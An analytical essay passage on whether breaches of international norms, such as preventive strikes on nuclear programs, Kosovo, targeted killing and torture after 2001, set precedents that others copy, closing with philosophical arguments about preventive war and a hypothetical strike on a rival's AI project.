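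India came closer in April 2003, when its foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, said that if weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and a lack of democracy justified a preemptive strike, Pakistan deserved one more than any other country. Pakistan replied that India was "a fit case" for the same treatment. Both nuclear powers had opposed the invasion of Iraq, yet within weeks of it they were applying the US criteria to each other. A few days later India said the comparison was rhetorical, and neither country attacked.

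North Korea and Iran, which Bush had named along with Iraq as members of an "axis of evil", argued from precedent more bluntly. North Korea announced in February 2003 that preemptive attacks were not the exclusive right of the United States. Iran's defense minister said much the same about preventive operations in 2004. Glaving reads both statements as reactions to American threats, not as sincere acceptance of the doctrine. That seems right, but a government that feels threatened is still more dangerous when it can cite a precedent for attacking.

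President Putin tied Russia's position to other states' behavior more explicitly than anyone else. In October 2003, according to Gathii, he said that if preventive strikes became more widespread, Russia reserved the right "to react in a similar way". Taken at face value, he was treating other states' strikes as a precedent for Russia's own. But the statement is weaker evidence that precedent changed Russia's position, because Russia had already threatened in 2002 to strike guerrilla bases in Georgia. Putin also kept saying that any Russian action would comply with international law, and he condemned the invasion of Iraq.

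Many American commentators worried that China might apply the doctrine to Taiwan. To test this, Silverstone searched translated Chinese media from July 2002 to December 2006 and found 26 items on preemption or preventive war. Of these, 23 described the doctrine as a tool of American hegemony, and none showed any inclination to adopt it for China. Silverstone also visited Changsha in November 2008 and interviewed 120 graduate students and 18 faculty members in politics and international law, along with a general and several other teachers at a military university. None of them thought that looser rules on striking first would serve China's security.

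Silverstone cautions that this sample cannot represent the Chinese government. The evidence is also limited because participants in group discussions with an American visitor had little reason to argue for preventive war, and the media reports came largely from party, state or army outlets. When Taiwan came up, everyone said it was a domestic matter to which preventive war did not apply. So China's rejection of the doctrine is very little evidence of whether it would use force over Taiwan, where people most expected it to.

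Scholars disagree about whether the ban on preventive force changed in this period. Gathii's legal analysis found that it had not, and Glaving's political analysis agreed. But Fisk and Ramos (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, describe preventive self-defense as a cascading norm, meaning one that is gaining followers. Schmidt and Trenta (2018), in *Changes in the Law of Self-Defence?*, list that work and Michael Reisman and Andrea Armstrong's 2006 study of claims to preemptive self-defense among the many that see a more relaxed standard since 2001.

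Scholars disagree partly about what counts as a claim. Reisman and Armstrong treated China's 2005 law authorizing "non-peaceful means" against Taiwanese secession as evidence of a harder policy, while Glaving replies that the law asserts no right to preemptive or preventive force. The distinction between attacks on states and attacks on terrorists matters more. Schmidt and Trenta argue that the Obama administration, more than Bush's, deliberately redefined "imminent". In 2011 Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said that other countries increasingly accepted "a more flexible understanding" of the word for terrorist groups. Schmidt and Trenta examined the policies of eight other countries, including Britain, Israel, Brazil and Russia, and concluded that a significant number of states, among them China, India and Britain, had largely followed the American model.

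Most governments rejected an openly claimed new right for a strong state to attack another over a danger that might arise someday. But many accepted, or used themselves, a looser reading of an existing legal term to justify force against armed groups they also wanted to fight. A government planning a drastic action would learn from this to make a modest legal argument, and anyone worried about precedents should pay attention to such arguments, because other states may be more likely to adopt them.

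Imitation is still not the only explanation. All these countries faced terrorists, and more of them could get armed drones. History News Network's *The Coming Age of Preventive War* argued that the old restraint was collapsing because of technological and social change, not because of any single nation or leader. If so, some of the followers would have taken the same position without an American example, though perhaps later and with less confidence that their allies would go along.

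### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, nuclear scientists and military infrastructure. On June 22, American bombers hit three nuclear sites, including the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Israel called Iran's nuclear and missile programs an imminent threat to its existence. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop Iran from acquiring and using a nuclear weapon.

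Both governments relied on self-defense rather than claiming a new right to prevention. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case, appealing to this exception would confirm the ban on force. But their description of the threat stretched the exception a long way. The IAEA's board had just declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors, and Iran had enriched uranium well beyond what its civilian reactors needed. Senaratne and Mahingoda emphasize in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold*, however, that the agency had not found that Iran was actively producing a weapon.

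Senaratne and Mahingoda describe Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran as the culmination of a shift that began with Osirak and continued through al-Kibar and the Bush doctrine. They argue that the earlier Israeli strikes helped to normalize force against suspected weapons programs. They show that the attacks were similar, but not that each made the next more likely. Israel and Iran had also attacked each other directly in April and October 2024, which gave Israel an argument it had lacked in Syria. Some lawyers asked whether the June operation had started a new war or continued an existing one.

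Other governments disagreed about the attacks on Iran. The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law, and many Arab and Muslim states condemned Israel's attack. The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and called Iran the main source of instability in the region. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that neutralizing Iran's nuclear sites could be a legitimate goal but that the American strikes had no legal basis. The UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn any country.

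In February 2026, about eight months after their first campaign against Iran, the United States and Israel attacked it again, starting the war in which Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers. The previous gaps between attacks on nuclear programs were 26 years after Osirak and almost 18 after al-Kibar. The two governments had learned from the first campaign how Iran would retaliate and how much protest to expect, which may have made the second easier to order. The first campaign had also left the underlying dispute unsettled, so the 2026 attack looks more like a continuation of the same conflict than a result of precedent. Counting it as an independent case of imitation would be a mistake.

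### Repetition, imitation and weaker objections

The clearest pattern is that Israel attacked again. In June 1981, Begin said the raid would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel". Israeli leaders have treated it as one, and the policy of using force to stop hostile neighbors from getting nuclear weapons still bears his name. In 2004, according to Gathii, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon said Israel would consider "all options" if Iran kept its nuclear program. When Israel admitted the al-Kibar strike in 2018, its intelligence minister presented it as a warning to Iran.

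A simpler explanation is that Israel's situation hardly changed. It is a small country with hostile neighbors, a strong air force and a lasting fear of any enemy with a nuclear bomb. Those conditions led to the first raid without any Israeli precedent, and they could have led to the later ones too. Israel probably learned from Osirak that a successful raid would bring a unanimous condemnation, a short delay in receiving some jets and not much else. If that encouraged later Israeli governments, the weak punishment was as much a cause as the raid itself, and a harsher response in 1981 might have discouraged them.

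*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, provides the best test of these rival accounts. It covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear program. There were few actual attacks, and most happened during wars that had already begun. The Allies bombed and sabotaged heavy-water production in Nazi-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991. Iran hit Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, eight months before Israel did.

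Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when the two states had fought violently before, when the country developing the technology was highly autocratic, and when the two had sharply different foreign policy interests. These conditions all concern the attacker and its target, not whether another state has recently set an example. Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 fit them well, so one could have identified both as likely Israeli targets without knowing about Osirak. This favors skepticism about precedent but doesn't settle the matter, because with so few attacks, a moderate effect of precedent would be very hard to detect.

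Other states have imitated preventive attacks much less often than the original attackers have repeated them. The most suggestive early case is India, which reportedly considered a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s. Osirak had shown that such a raid could work. But India did not attack, and in 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. Fear that others might copy Osirak may have helped produce this new restraint, which is the opposite of what the erosion theory predicts. Pakistan's ability to retaliate against Indian reactors probably mattered at least as much.

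The United States is the only other government known to have bombed a nuclear program outside an ongoing war, if its 2025 strikes count as outside one. American opinion of the Osirak raid had improved long before then. In 1991, Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, gave the former commander of Israel's air force a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the Gulf War easier. In 2002, as vice president, Cheney was among the strongest advocates of invading Iraq, and he may have taken Osirak as a model. But Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait would have changed American opinion of the raid even if nobody had wanted to repeat it.

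Governments have borrowed the language of preemption more often than they have copied earlier preventive attacks. India called its 2019 air raid on a militant camp inside Pakistan preemptive. When Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he invoked self-defense under the UN Charter and accused Ukraine of wanting nuclear weapons. That May, he described the invasion as a preemptive response to aggression. This speech probably should not be traced to his conditional warning of 2003, since Russia had its own aims in Ukraine and offered several other excuses. His claim of self-defense also failed to persuade most states. In March 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 141 to five to deplore the invasion.

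That vote also makes it hard to argue that objections to preventive force have steadily weakened. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, argued after the Bush doctrine that a norm's decline depends more on how other states react than on what the United States or Israel does. By that measure the norm's strength has varied, with condemnation unanimous in 1981, widespread in 2003, almost absent in 2007, overwhelming in 2022 and divided in 2025.

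Western governments clearly objected less to preventive attacks in 2025 than in 1981. The United States, Britain and France all voted for Resolution 487 in 1981. In 2025 the United States itself bombed Iran, and Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the American strikes were meant to reduce a grave threat. Only Macron called them unlawful, and he sympathized with their purpose. But these governments' interests had also changed. France had built the reactor that was attacked in 1981, and Western governments then feared revolutionary Iran more than Iraq. By 2025, Iran had antagonized Western governments for decades and had given inspectors reasons for suspicion.

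Japan's responses to the two attacks on Iran in June 2025 offer a cleaner comparison, because the target and the month were the same. When Israel attacked on June 13, Japan's foreign minister strongly condemned it and called the use of force during negotiations unacceptable. When the United States joined in nine days later, Japan's prime minister declined to give a legal judgment, and the government expressed understanding for the American aim of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran. Iran's program had not changed enough to explain the difference. Japan depends on the United States for its defense and was much less willing to apply the rule to it.

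## Which other exceptions were copied, and which broken norms recovered?

Preventive attacks on nuclear programs have been too rare to show much about precedent by themselves. Governments have broken other norms more often, sometimes with an excuse that any other government could reuse. Later governments copied some of these breaches widely and others hardly at all.

### Kosovo, the special case

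In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, a province of Serbia. NATO acted without the UN Security Council's authorization, in breach of the UN Charter. *The Precedential Value of the Kosovo Non-Precedent Precedent for Crimea* (Goldsmith, 2014) quotes Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, who said that NATO wanted a justification "without establishing new doctrines or precedents" that others might misuse. NATO therefore listed the circumstances that made this war necessary instead of claiming a general right to fight humanitarian wars.

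The worry returned in February 2008, when Kosovo declared independence and most Western states recognized it over Serbia's objections. In the US State Department's *U.S. Recognizes Kosovo as Independent State* (2008), Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice called Kosovo a special case that "cannot be seen as a precedent for any other situation".

Russia had long opposed unilateral secession, even for Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two separatist regions of Georgia that it protected. Soon after the recognition of Kosovo, the lower house of Russia's parliament voted to open consulates in both regions but did not recognize them, according to the news report *Georgia: Russia formally recognizes separatist regions* (2008). That August, Georgia tried to retake South Ossetia by force, and Russia invaded Georgia. On August 26, President Dmitry Medvedev recognized both regions as states. In *Statement by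 President of Russia Dmitry Medvedev* (2008), he accused Georgia of genocide and mentioned Kosovo only in passing. He made the comparison more directly in a BBC interview the same day, saying that "if Kosovo is a special case, this is also a special case", according to the Acronym Institute's transcript (2008).

Russia used the argument again after its troops took control of Crimea in 2014. In *Address by President of the Russian Federation*, Putin called Kosovo "a precedent our western colleagues created with their own hands". He also mocked the claim that Kosovo was a special case because so many people had died there, saying that by this logic every conflict would have to produce deaths. Posner points out in *The Kosovo precedent* that Putin was citing two precedents, the 1999 war to justify Russia's military intervention and Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence to justify Crimea's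 secession. Axios' *Putin defends Ukraine invasion in meeting with UN chief* (2022) describes a third use. Putin asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, whether Kosovo had not shown that two "republics" in eastern Ukraine could secede without Kyiv's permission. Guterres answered that the UN did not recognize Kosovo, and Putin dismissed the answer.

Calling Kosovo unique did not stop Russia from citing it as a precedent. Russia copied the claim of uniqueness along with the rest of the justification. Goldsmith concludes that nobody can settle an act's value as a precedent at the time, because that depends on how others later use it.

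Russia might well have done all this without Kosovo. *The 'Kosovo Precedent'* (Ingimundarson, 2022) argues that Russia wanted to keep Georgia and Ukraine out of NATO, which had promised both countries eventual membership in April 2008. The timing also counts against a strong effect, since Russia declined to recognize the Georgian regions in the spring, when the precedent was fresh, and changed its mind only after a war. Even The American Conservative's *Kosovo, Crimea, and Precedents*, which blames the Kosovo war for damaging the international order, concedes that Russia might have annexed Crimea anyway.

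Russia borrowed procedure and legal argument from the Kosovo case as well as a phrase. Crimea's declaration of independence was clearly modeled on Kosovo's, and Russia recognized Crimea as a state before absorbing it. Putin also quoted the International Court of Justice, which had advised in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration did not violate international law. *Kosovo, South Ossetia, and Crimea* (2014), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, describes Russia as building a revisionist version of international law to serve its foreign policy. Russia did not follow the parts of the precedent that would have been inconvenient. Kosovo's constitution forbids it to join another state, and the Court had said that declarations connected with an unlawful use of force are illegal. The Kosovo precedent probably affected how Russia took Crimea more than whether it did.

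The excuse persuaded few governments. Ingimundarson counts about 100 states that have recognized Kosovo, but by 2022 only four besides Russia had recognized the Georgian regions, and about 15 had accepted the annexation of Crimea. It may have worked better as an answer to Western critics. In Baker's *Sovereignty vs. Self-Rule*, Samuel Charap, a Russia specialist who visited Moscow in 2014, says Russians kept citing Kosovo to defend the intervention, arguing that "you guys do the same thing."

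Other governments' behavior is better evidence that precedents matter. Five members of the European Union still refuse to recognize Kosovo, against the wishes of close allies. Spain fears that recognition would encourage Catalan and Basque separatists, and Cyprus, Greece, Romania and Slovakia have similar worries about their own territory or their neighbors'. They would be unlikely to hold out if they thought precedents had no effect. The United States had tried to keep the Kosovo war from becoming a precedent, but Goldsmith recalls that the Obama administration invoked it in 2013, when it was planning to bomb Syria.

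### Targeted killing

A targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a specific person who is not in its custody. States had long done this in secret, but in November 2000, during the second Palestinian uprising, Israel began to acknowledge such killings and defend them as lawful. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, said that the United States opposed targeted assassinations and regarded them as extrajudicial killings. Sixteen months later, an American drone killed an al-Qaeda suspect in Yemen. In 2004 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Israel's killing of Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas.

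The attacks of September 11 explain this reversal much better than Israel's example does. But Israel had already made the legal argument that members of armed groups were combatants in a continuing conflict, and American lawyers relied on a similar one. The United States later carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

Other countries followed. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not yet approved military action. Prime Minister David Cameron called the strike self-defense. Turkey used its own drones to hunt Kurdish militants in Iraq and Syria.

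The first users also widened the exception. In January 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general and therefore a state official. In September 2025 it began sinking boats that it said were carrying drugs from South America, and by the end of the year it had killed more than 100 people. The Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, an argument that lawyers had developed for use against al-Qaeda.

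The most direct evidence of copying concerns killings that nobody has admitted. *The Guardian* reported in April 2024 that Indian intelligence officers had taken Israel's Mossad as a model for killing militants in Pakistan. The officers also said their superiors had discussed what India could learn from Saudi Arabia's murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. India denies carrying out such killings. The officers' account would be strong evidence of copying, but the sources are anonymous. Saudi Arabia had faced few consequences for the murder, which may have impressed Indian officials more than any legal argument.

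The United States may never have had a strong norm against assassination. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that until 2001 American policy contained norms against both torture and assassination. *How Norms Die* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), a reply to Kutz, finds this more plausible for torture. The United States had, after all, repeatedly tried to kill Fidel Castro. If the norm against assassination was always weak, drone strikes eroded it less than they seem to have.

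### "Unwilling or unable"

A related exception is the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state may attack an armed group in another country without that country's consent if the government there will not or cannot stop the group. Israel and Turkey had acted on similar reasoning for decades. The United States stated the doctrine formally in September 2014, in a letter to the UN about its strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Within a year Canada, Turkey and Australia had sent letters making much the same argument. Germany joined the campaign but made a narrower claim, that Syria had lost control of the territory Islamic State occupied.

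Some states later used the exception against very different enemies. Turkey claimed self-defense in 2018 and 2019 when it attacked Kurdish forces in Syria, the main local partner of the United States. In May 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India bombed sites in Pakistan and said Pakistan had taken no visible step against the terrorists on its territory. Five months later, Pakistan bombed targets in Afghanistan, whose Taliban government it accused of sheltering militants.

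Many states still reject the doctrine. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has insisted that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret the Charter's article on self-defense. These protests have not stopped the practice from spreading. But the doctrine can't explain why India, Pakistan and Turkey wanted to attack, because India and Pakistan had fought for decades before 2014 and Turkish troops were already entering Iraq in the 1990s.

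It may have made the attacks easier to get away with. When Israel bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Tunisia in 1985, the Security Council condemned the raid, with only the United States abstaining. The Council condemned neither the American strikes in Syria in 2014 nor the Indian ones in 2025, partly because the Palestinians had many supporters at the UN and Islamic State had none.

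### Torture after 2001

The ban on torture permits no exceptions, even in war, but between late 2001 and early 2009 the CIA ran a program of kidnapping, secret detention and torture of suspected terrorists. McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, argued that members of the Bush administration had deliberately tried to revise the norm, and that Americans had come to accept torture as a useful weapon. McKeown thought the norm was still widely accepted abroad but warned that more torture by liberal states might cause an international crisis of legitimacy.

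Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, tested whether this had happened. They used data on 202 countries from 1981 to 2011 that score each country's use of torture every year from 0 to 2 (the most abuse), based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The world average rose mostly between 1981 and 1990, long before the CIA program, and stayed roughly flat after 2000. If the American example had led governments everywhere to torture more, the average should have risen after the program began.

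Schmidt and Sikkink then looked separately at the 40 countries that had actively helped the CIA by seizing suspects, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on its behalf. Before 2001 these countries' average score did not differ significantly from everyone else's. Afterwards they tortured more than the rest. Closer monitoring of the CIA's partners after publicity does not seem to explain this result, because the investigation that exposed European partners came out in 2007, while almost all of the jump in scores in 2006 and 2007 came from countries outside Europe, such as Algeria, Jordan and Malaysia. *Partners in Crime*, the pair's companion study, found that the democracies among the partners did not get worse.

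This is some of the best data on how a norm violation spreads, but it doesn't isolate the effect of precedent. Governments that agreed to help the CIA may already have been planning harsher measures against their own opponents. Besides gaining an example to cite, they worked alongside the torturers and could expect a powerful ally not to complain about what they did next.

A few governments did cite the American example. After a coup attempt, officials in the Comoros said they were using "enhanced interrogation techniques", the American euphemism. A European official said in 2004 that Sudan had borrowed the American concept of illegal combatants. When an American diplomat complained about detentions and torture in the Gambia, the speaker of its parliament compared his country's policies to those at Guantanamo Bay. China, Iran and Cuba instead accused the United States of hypocrisy, which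 undermined its standing to object but implied that the ban was right.

The United States publicly denied that it tortured and never openly claimed a right to do so, while its lawyers argued in secret memos that the president could authorize torture. Schmidt and Sikkink see this as a hidden attack on the validity of the ban, presented in public as an argument about how the ban applied. If they are right, an observer who heard only the public argument would have underestimated the danger to the ban.

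Resistance was strongest where officials feared the courts. The Dutch delayed sending troops to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years because they worried that their prisoners might end up in Guantanamo. In 2009 an Italian court tried 23 Americans in their absence and convicted them of kidnapping a man in Milan. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Macedonia, Poland and other countries that had helped the CIA. According to Lesch, the UN Committee against Torture found both Israel and the United States in breach of the ban on torture and then restated that the ban was absolute. The violations left the rule clearer, at least on paper. The Obama administration ended the CIA's program but punished none of those responsible.

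A UN vote in November 2025 is weaker evidence of a new setback than it seems. UN members had traditionally adopted a periodic resolution against torture by consensus, according to the European Union's *EU Explanation of Vote* (2025), but this time it went to a vote. *Does the United States Still Oppose Torture?* (Rona, 2025) reports that the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joined only by Argentina and Israel, while 169 countries voted in favor. However, UN records show that the same three countries were also the only ones to vote against a text on social development. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025) states that US "no" votes in the committee did not signal a dispute over the merits of the causes.

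Formal support for the ban on torture is still nearly universal, but compliance remains poor. In October 2025, Alice Jill Edwards, the UN's expert on torture, described survivors whose torturers had filmed them for propaganda, as quoted in the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *Special Rapporteur on torture warns about the inhumanity of ongoing conflicts*.

### Chemical weapons after Syria

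On August 21, 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American estimate. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line and threatened to bomb Syria, but he accepted a Russian proposal instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons, and gave up a declared stock of about 1,300 tons. But it secretly kept some, and it later attacked other towns with sarin and chlorine.

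Punishment came late and unevenly. The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017, and again in 2018 together with Britain and France. After Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that had blamed the Syrian government, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave its own inspectors the power to identify who was responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The Security Council had not authorized the missile strikes, so in trying to uphold the ban on chemical weapons, the three governments put more strain on the ban on force. Britain defended the 2018 strikes as humanitarian intervention, an argument it had used over Kosovo.

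Others have used chemical weapons since, usually on a smaller scale. Russian operatives used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. Dutch and German intelligence said in July 2025 that such attacks had become widespread. The United States also concluded in 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024. Russia and Sudan deny the accusations.

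Russia may have learned from Syria's use of chemical weapons how light the punishment could be, since Russia had helped to limit it. But driving soldiers out of trenches with gas is a century-old tactic, so Russia didn't need a recent example to copy. No government has claimed a right to use chemical weapons, so none has offered a justification that others could reuse. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government invited inspectors to look for whatever was left of his stockpile.

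### Conquest since 1945

For most of history, states could lawfully acquire territory by conquest. The UN Charter ended that right, and conquest declined. The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that after 1945 states had mostly stopped trying to conquer whole countries but went on seizing small pieces of territory.

The consequences for conquerors have varied widely. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorized force and a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. Indonesia held East Timor for 24 years before giving it up. Morocco still controls most of Western Sahara and Israel still holds the Golan Heights, and the United States recognized both claims during President Trump's first term.

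Eight years of Russian control over Crimea did not make other governments more tolerant of conquest. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm that Crimea belonged to Ukraine. In October 2022, after Russia claimed four more Ukrainian regions, the Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to reject the annexation. The second attempt was far bloodier and harder to ignore, which probably explains much of the increase in opposition.

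Opposition has since weakened in the United States, which did most to organize it. In February 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution calling on Russia to withdraw, which passed by 93 votes to 18 with 65 abstentions. That November, an American draft peace plan proposed treating Crimea and two other regions as Russian in practice. Trump also refused for a year to rule out taking Greenland from Denmark, an ally, by force, before saying in January 2026 that he would not use force. No wave of conquests has followed. Venezuela held a referendum in December 2023 on annexing two-thirds of Guyana but did not invade.

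### Comparing the cases

| Case | Power of the first violator | How general the justification was | Punishment | Did others gain by copying? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 and 2008 | Very high (NATO) | Narrow: a "special case" | Almost none | A little: an answer to critics, few recognitions | Russia reused the argument over Georgia, Crimea and eastern Ukraine |
| Targeted killing | Moderate (Israel), then very high (United States) | Broad: any dangerous member of an armed group | Almost none | Yes: dead enemies at low risk | Wide spread, and new kinds of target |
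| "Unwilling or unable" | Moderate (Israel, Turkey), then very high (United States) | Broad: any country that fails to stop militants | Almost none | Yes: legal cover for cross-border strikes | Wide spread, with many states still objecting |
| Torture after 2001 | Very high (United States) | Denied in public, broad in secret memos | Some: court cases and lost cooperation | Little, except perhaps for the CIA's partners | More torture among partners, no global rise, ban intact in law |
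| Chemical weapons in Syria | Low, with Russian protection | None: Syria denied everything | Disarmament, missile strikes, suspension | Little | Scattered later use, no claimed right |
| Conquest (Iraq 1990, Russia since 2014) | Moderate (Iraq), high (Russia) | Narrow: historical claims to particular land | Expulsion of Iraq, sanctions on Russia | Sometimes: land, at great cost | No wave of copying, but weaker American opposition since 2025 |

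Other governments don't always copy a powerful state that breaks a norm. The United States used both targeted killing and torture against suspected terrorists in the same years, and other governments copied the targeted killing far more. The United States publicly defended the killing as lawful, with an argument that any state with violent enemies could use, and foreign courts seldom interfered. It denied the torture, and foreign prosecutors pursued the people involved. Drones were also becoming cheaper, which would have helped targeted killing spread regardless of the legal argument.

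In these cases, a breach spread most when many governments could apply its justification to their own enemies, when copying it brought a clear benefit, and when the first violator faced little punishment. Kosovo is a partial exception, because Russia generalized a justification that its original proponents had tried to keep narrow.

This evidence falls far short of proof. There are only six cases, and several of their features tend to occur together, so other explanations would fit about as well. The ratings in the table are rough judgments made with the outcomes already known. The cases are also famous, often because people argued about their consequences, so they probably exaggerate how often a breach becomes a precedent. A fair sample would include many more breaches like Tanzania's 1979 invasion of Uganda, which overthrew the dictator Idi Amin to little protest and which governments have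 rarely cited since.

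## What do the arguments for and against preventive war establish?

Critics of preventive war have made two kinds of objection, many of them in response to the Bush administration's 2002 strategy. One kind concerns what other governments would do with the same excuse. The other concerns the attack itself, including how little the attacker knows and whom the bombs would kill. If a government could bomb a rival's AI project and be certain that nobody would ever imitate the raid, only the first kind of objection would disappear.

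### Better now than later

In *Preventive War* (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban reduces the case for preventive war to two premises: the war would protect something valuable, namely the security of the state that starts it, and fighting now would be better than fighting later. On this argument, if both premises are true, the state may attack before the threat is imminent.

The second premise compares a war now with a war later, so it depends on the later war actually happening. Military Strategy Magazine quotes former US defense secretary William Perry's warning that the dangers of attacking North Korea would be "compounded two to three years from now", once the country was making a dozen bombs a year. Perry was right that delay would make an attack more dangerous. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006 and has since built dozens. But no American president attacked, North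 Korea has not used a nuclear weapon, and the worse war that would have justified an early one has not happened so far.

Hitler is the best example in favor of preventive war. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, argued in The Washington Post's *The Rules on Preventive Force* (2006) that other countries could have destroyed Nazism with relatively little loss if they had heeded Churchill's early warning. Luban accepts much of this but points out that the time to strike was probably 1935 or 1936, because by 1938 Britain needed months to build the forces to defeat Germany. Kissinger, who favored some preventive action, acknowledged that "when the scope for action is greatest, knowledge is at a minimum." Even Churchill, in a book published in 1937, still allowed that Hitler might turn out to be one of the great figures whose lives enrich history.

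In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer rejected the version of this argument that European statesmen had long used, that a state may attack to stop a rival from upsetting the balance of power. He thought a state may strike first only if the rival has shown an intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. A government that is merely ahead in AI does not meet these conditions, and neither does a careless one, because carelessness is not an intent to injure.

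Walzer gave two reasons against preventive war, both of which Luban examines. The first is that states would fight countless pointless wars if they accepted the two premises of the argument for it. The second is that nobody can do the calculation those premises require, since that would mean fighting some wars, forgoing others and comparing the results. Luban finds a further worry behind these. Allowing war only against imminent threats makes it a response to an attack that has more or less begun, whereas a doctrine of prevention makes it a response to things governments do all the time, such as developing weapons, forming alliances and moving troops. In the case of AI, the trigger could be a decision to build a data center, which is even more ordinary.

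The argument that nobody can calculate whether a preventive war saves lives would hold even if no other state copied the attack. But the same uncertainty weakens it as an argument for prohibition, because nobody can tell whether forbidding the war saves lives either. Luban recognizes this problem and answers that a moral rule should be judged by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time.

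### A permission open to every state

Kissinger supported action against Iraq but worried about the precedent it could set. He testified on September 26, 2002, that neither America nor the world would benefit from principles that let every nation decide for itself what threatened it and then claim "an unfettered right of preemption" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 107-798*). He wanted to justify the action by citing Iraq's violations of UN resolutions, a justification that would not require a universal principle.

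Luban turned this worry into an argument with three premises. The first is that states should judge a rule on the use of force by what would happen if states generally followed it. The second is that a general permission for preventive war would give many more states grounds to attack, based on evidence that reasonable people interpret differently. The third is that the additional wars would do more harm than the permission would prevent. Luban concludes that states should keep the ban, even if an occasional preventive war would do good.

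The second premise is the easiest to support. Kissinger warned in August 2002 that a universal principle would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. Luban adds Ethiopia and Eritrea, Israel and Syria, North Korea and Japan, and the two superpowers during the Cold War. He credits the philosopher Jeff McMahan with the qualification that many of these wars might still be wrong because they were unnecessary or disproportionate. An essay from the Carnegie Council cites a count by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. According to the essay, most countries that attack without immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively. A rule that excuses only preemption therefore covers very few wars, and extending it to prevention could excuse most of them.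 This history is also awkward for Luban, because all those governments attacked without waiting for permission.

A general permission would also make rivals more dangerous to each other. Luban takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two armed rivals may each need to fire first in self-defense because the other may be about to do the same. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, explains that while states accept a rule against striking first, each can usually wait safely, and knowing that the other can too makes waiting safer still. Once they accept that any state may strike first, each has reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear. With the invented payoffs used earlier, a government holds back only while it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Announcing a doctrine of preventive strikes could push both sides'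 estimates below that figure before either had attacked.

Shue makes an exception for enemies who will attack no matter what their target does, because a doctrine of striking first can't provoke them into anything they weren't already planning. A raid to prevent an uncontrollable AI would not fit this exception, even if the AI itself would be such an enemy. The raid would come before the AI existed, and it would hit a government that can respond, perhaps by hiding its data centers, working faster or attacking first. Kissinger's Washington Post column also made an exception, ruling out preventive force against major nuclear powers because a state that fears losing its weapons may use them first. That excludes an American attack on China, the AI strike people discuss most.

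Governments could also abuse the permission by exaggerating or inventing a threat. Luban gives this less weight than the other problems, because those would arise even if every government were honest. A precedent for AI strikes could therefore do harm even if nobody cited it in bad faith, and sincere governments with bad estimates might cause most of the harm.

The third premise is harder to defend. A critic can ask how many wars are too many, since a few small wars now might prevent a large one later. Luban replies that nobody can test this by experiment, so history is the only guide. States have mostly gone to war whenever they thought it served their interests, much as they would under a broad permission, and in the twentieth century this devastated Europe. The evidence is reasonable but rough, because those wars had many other causes.

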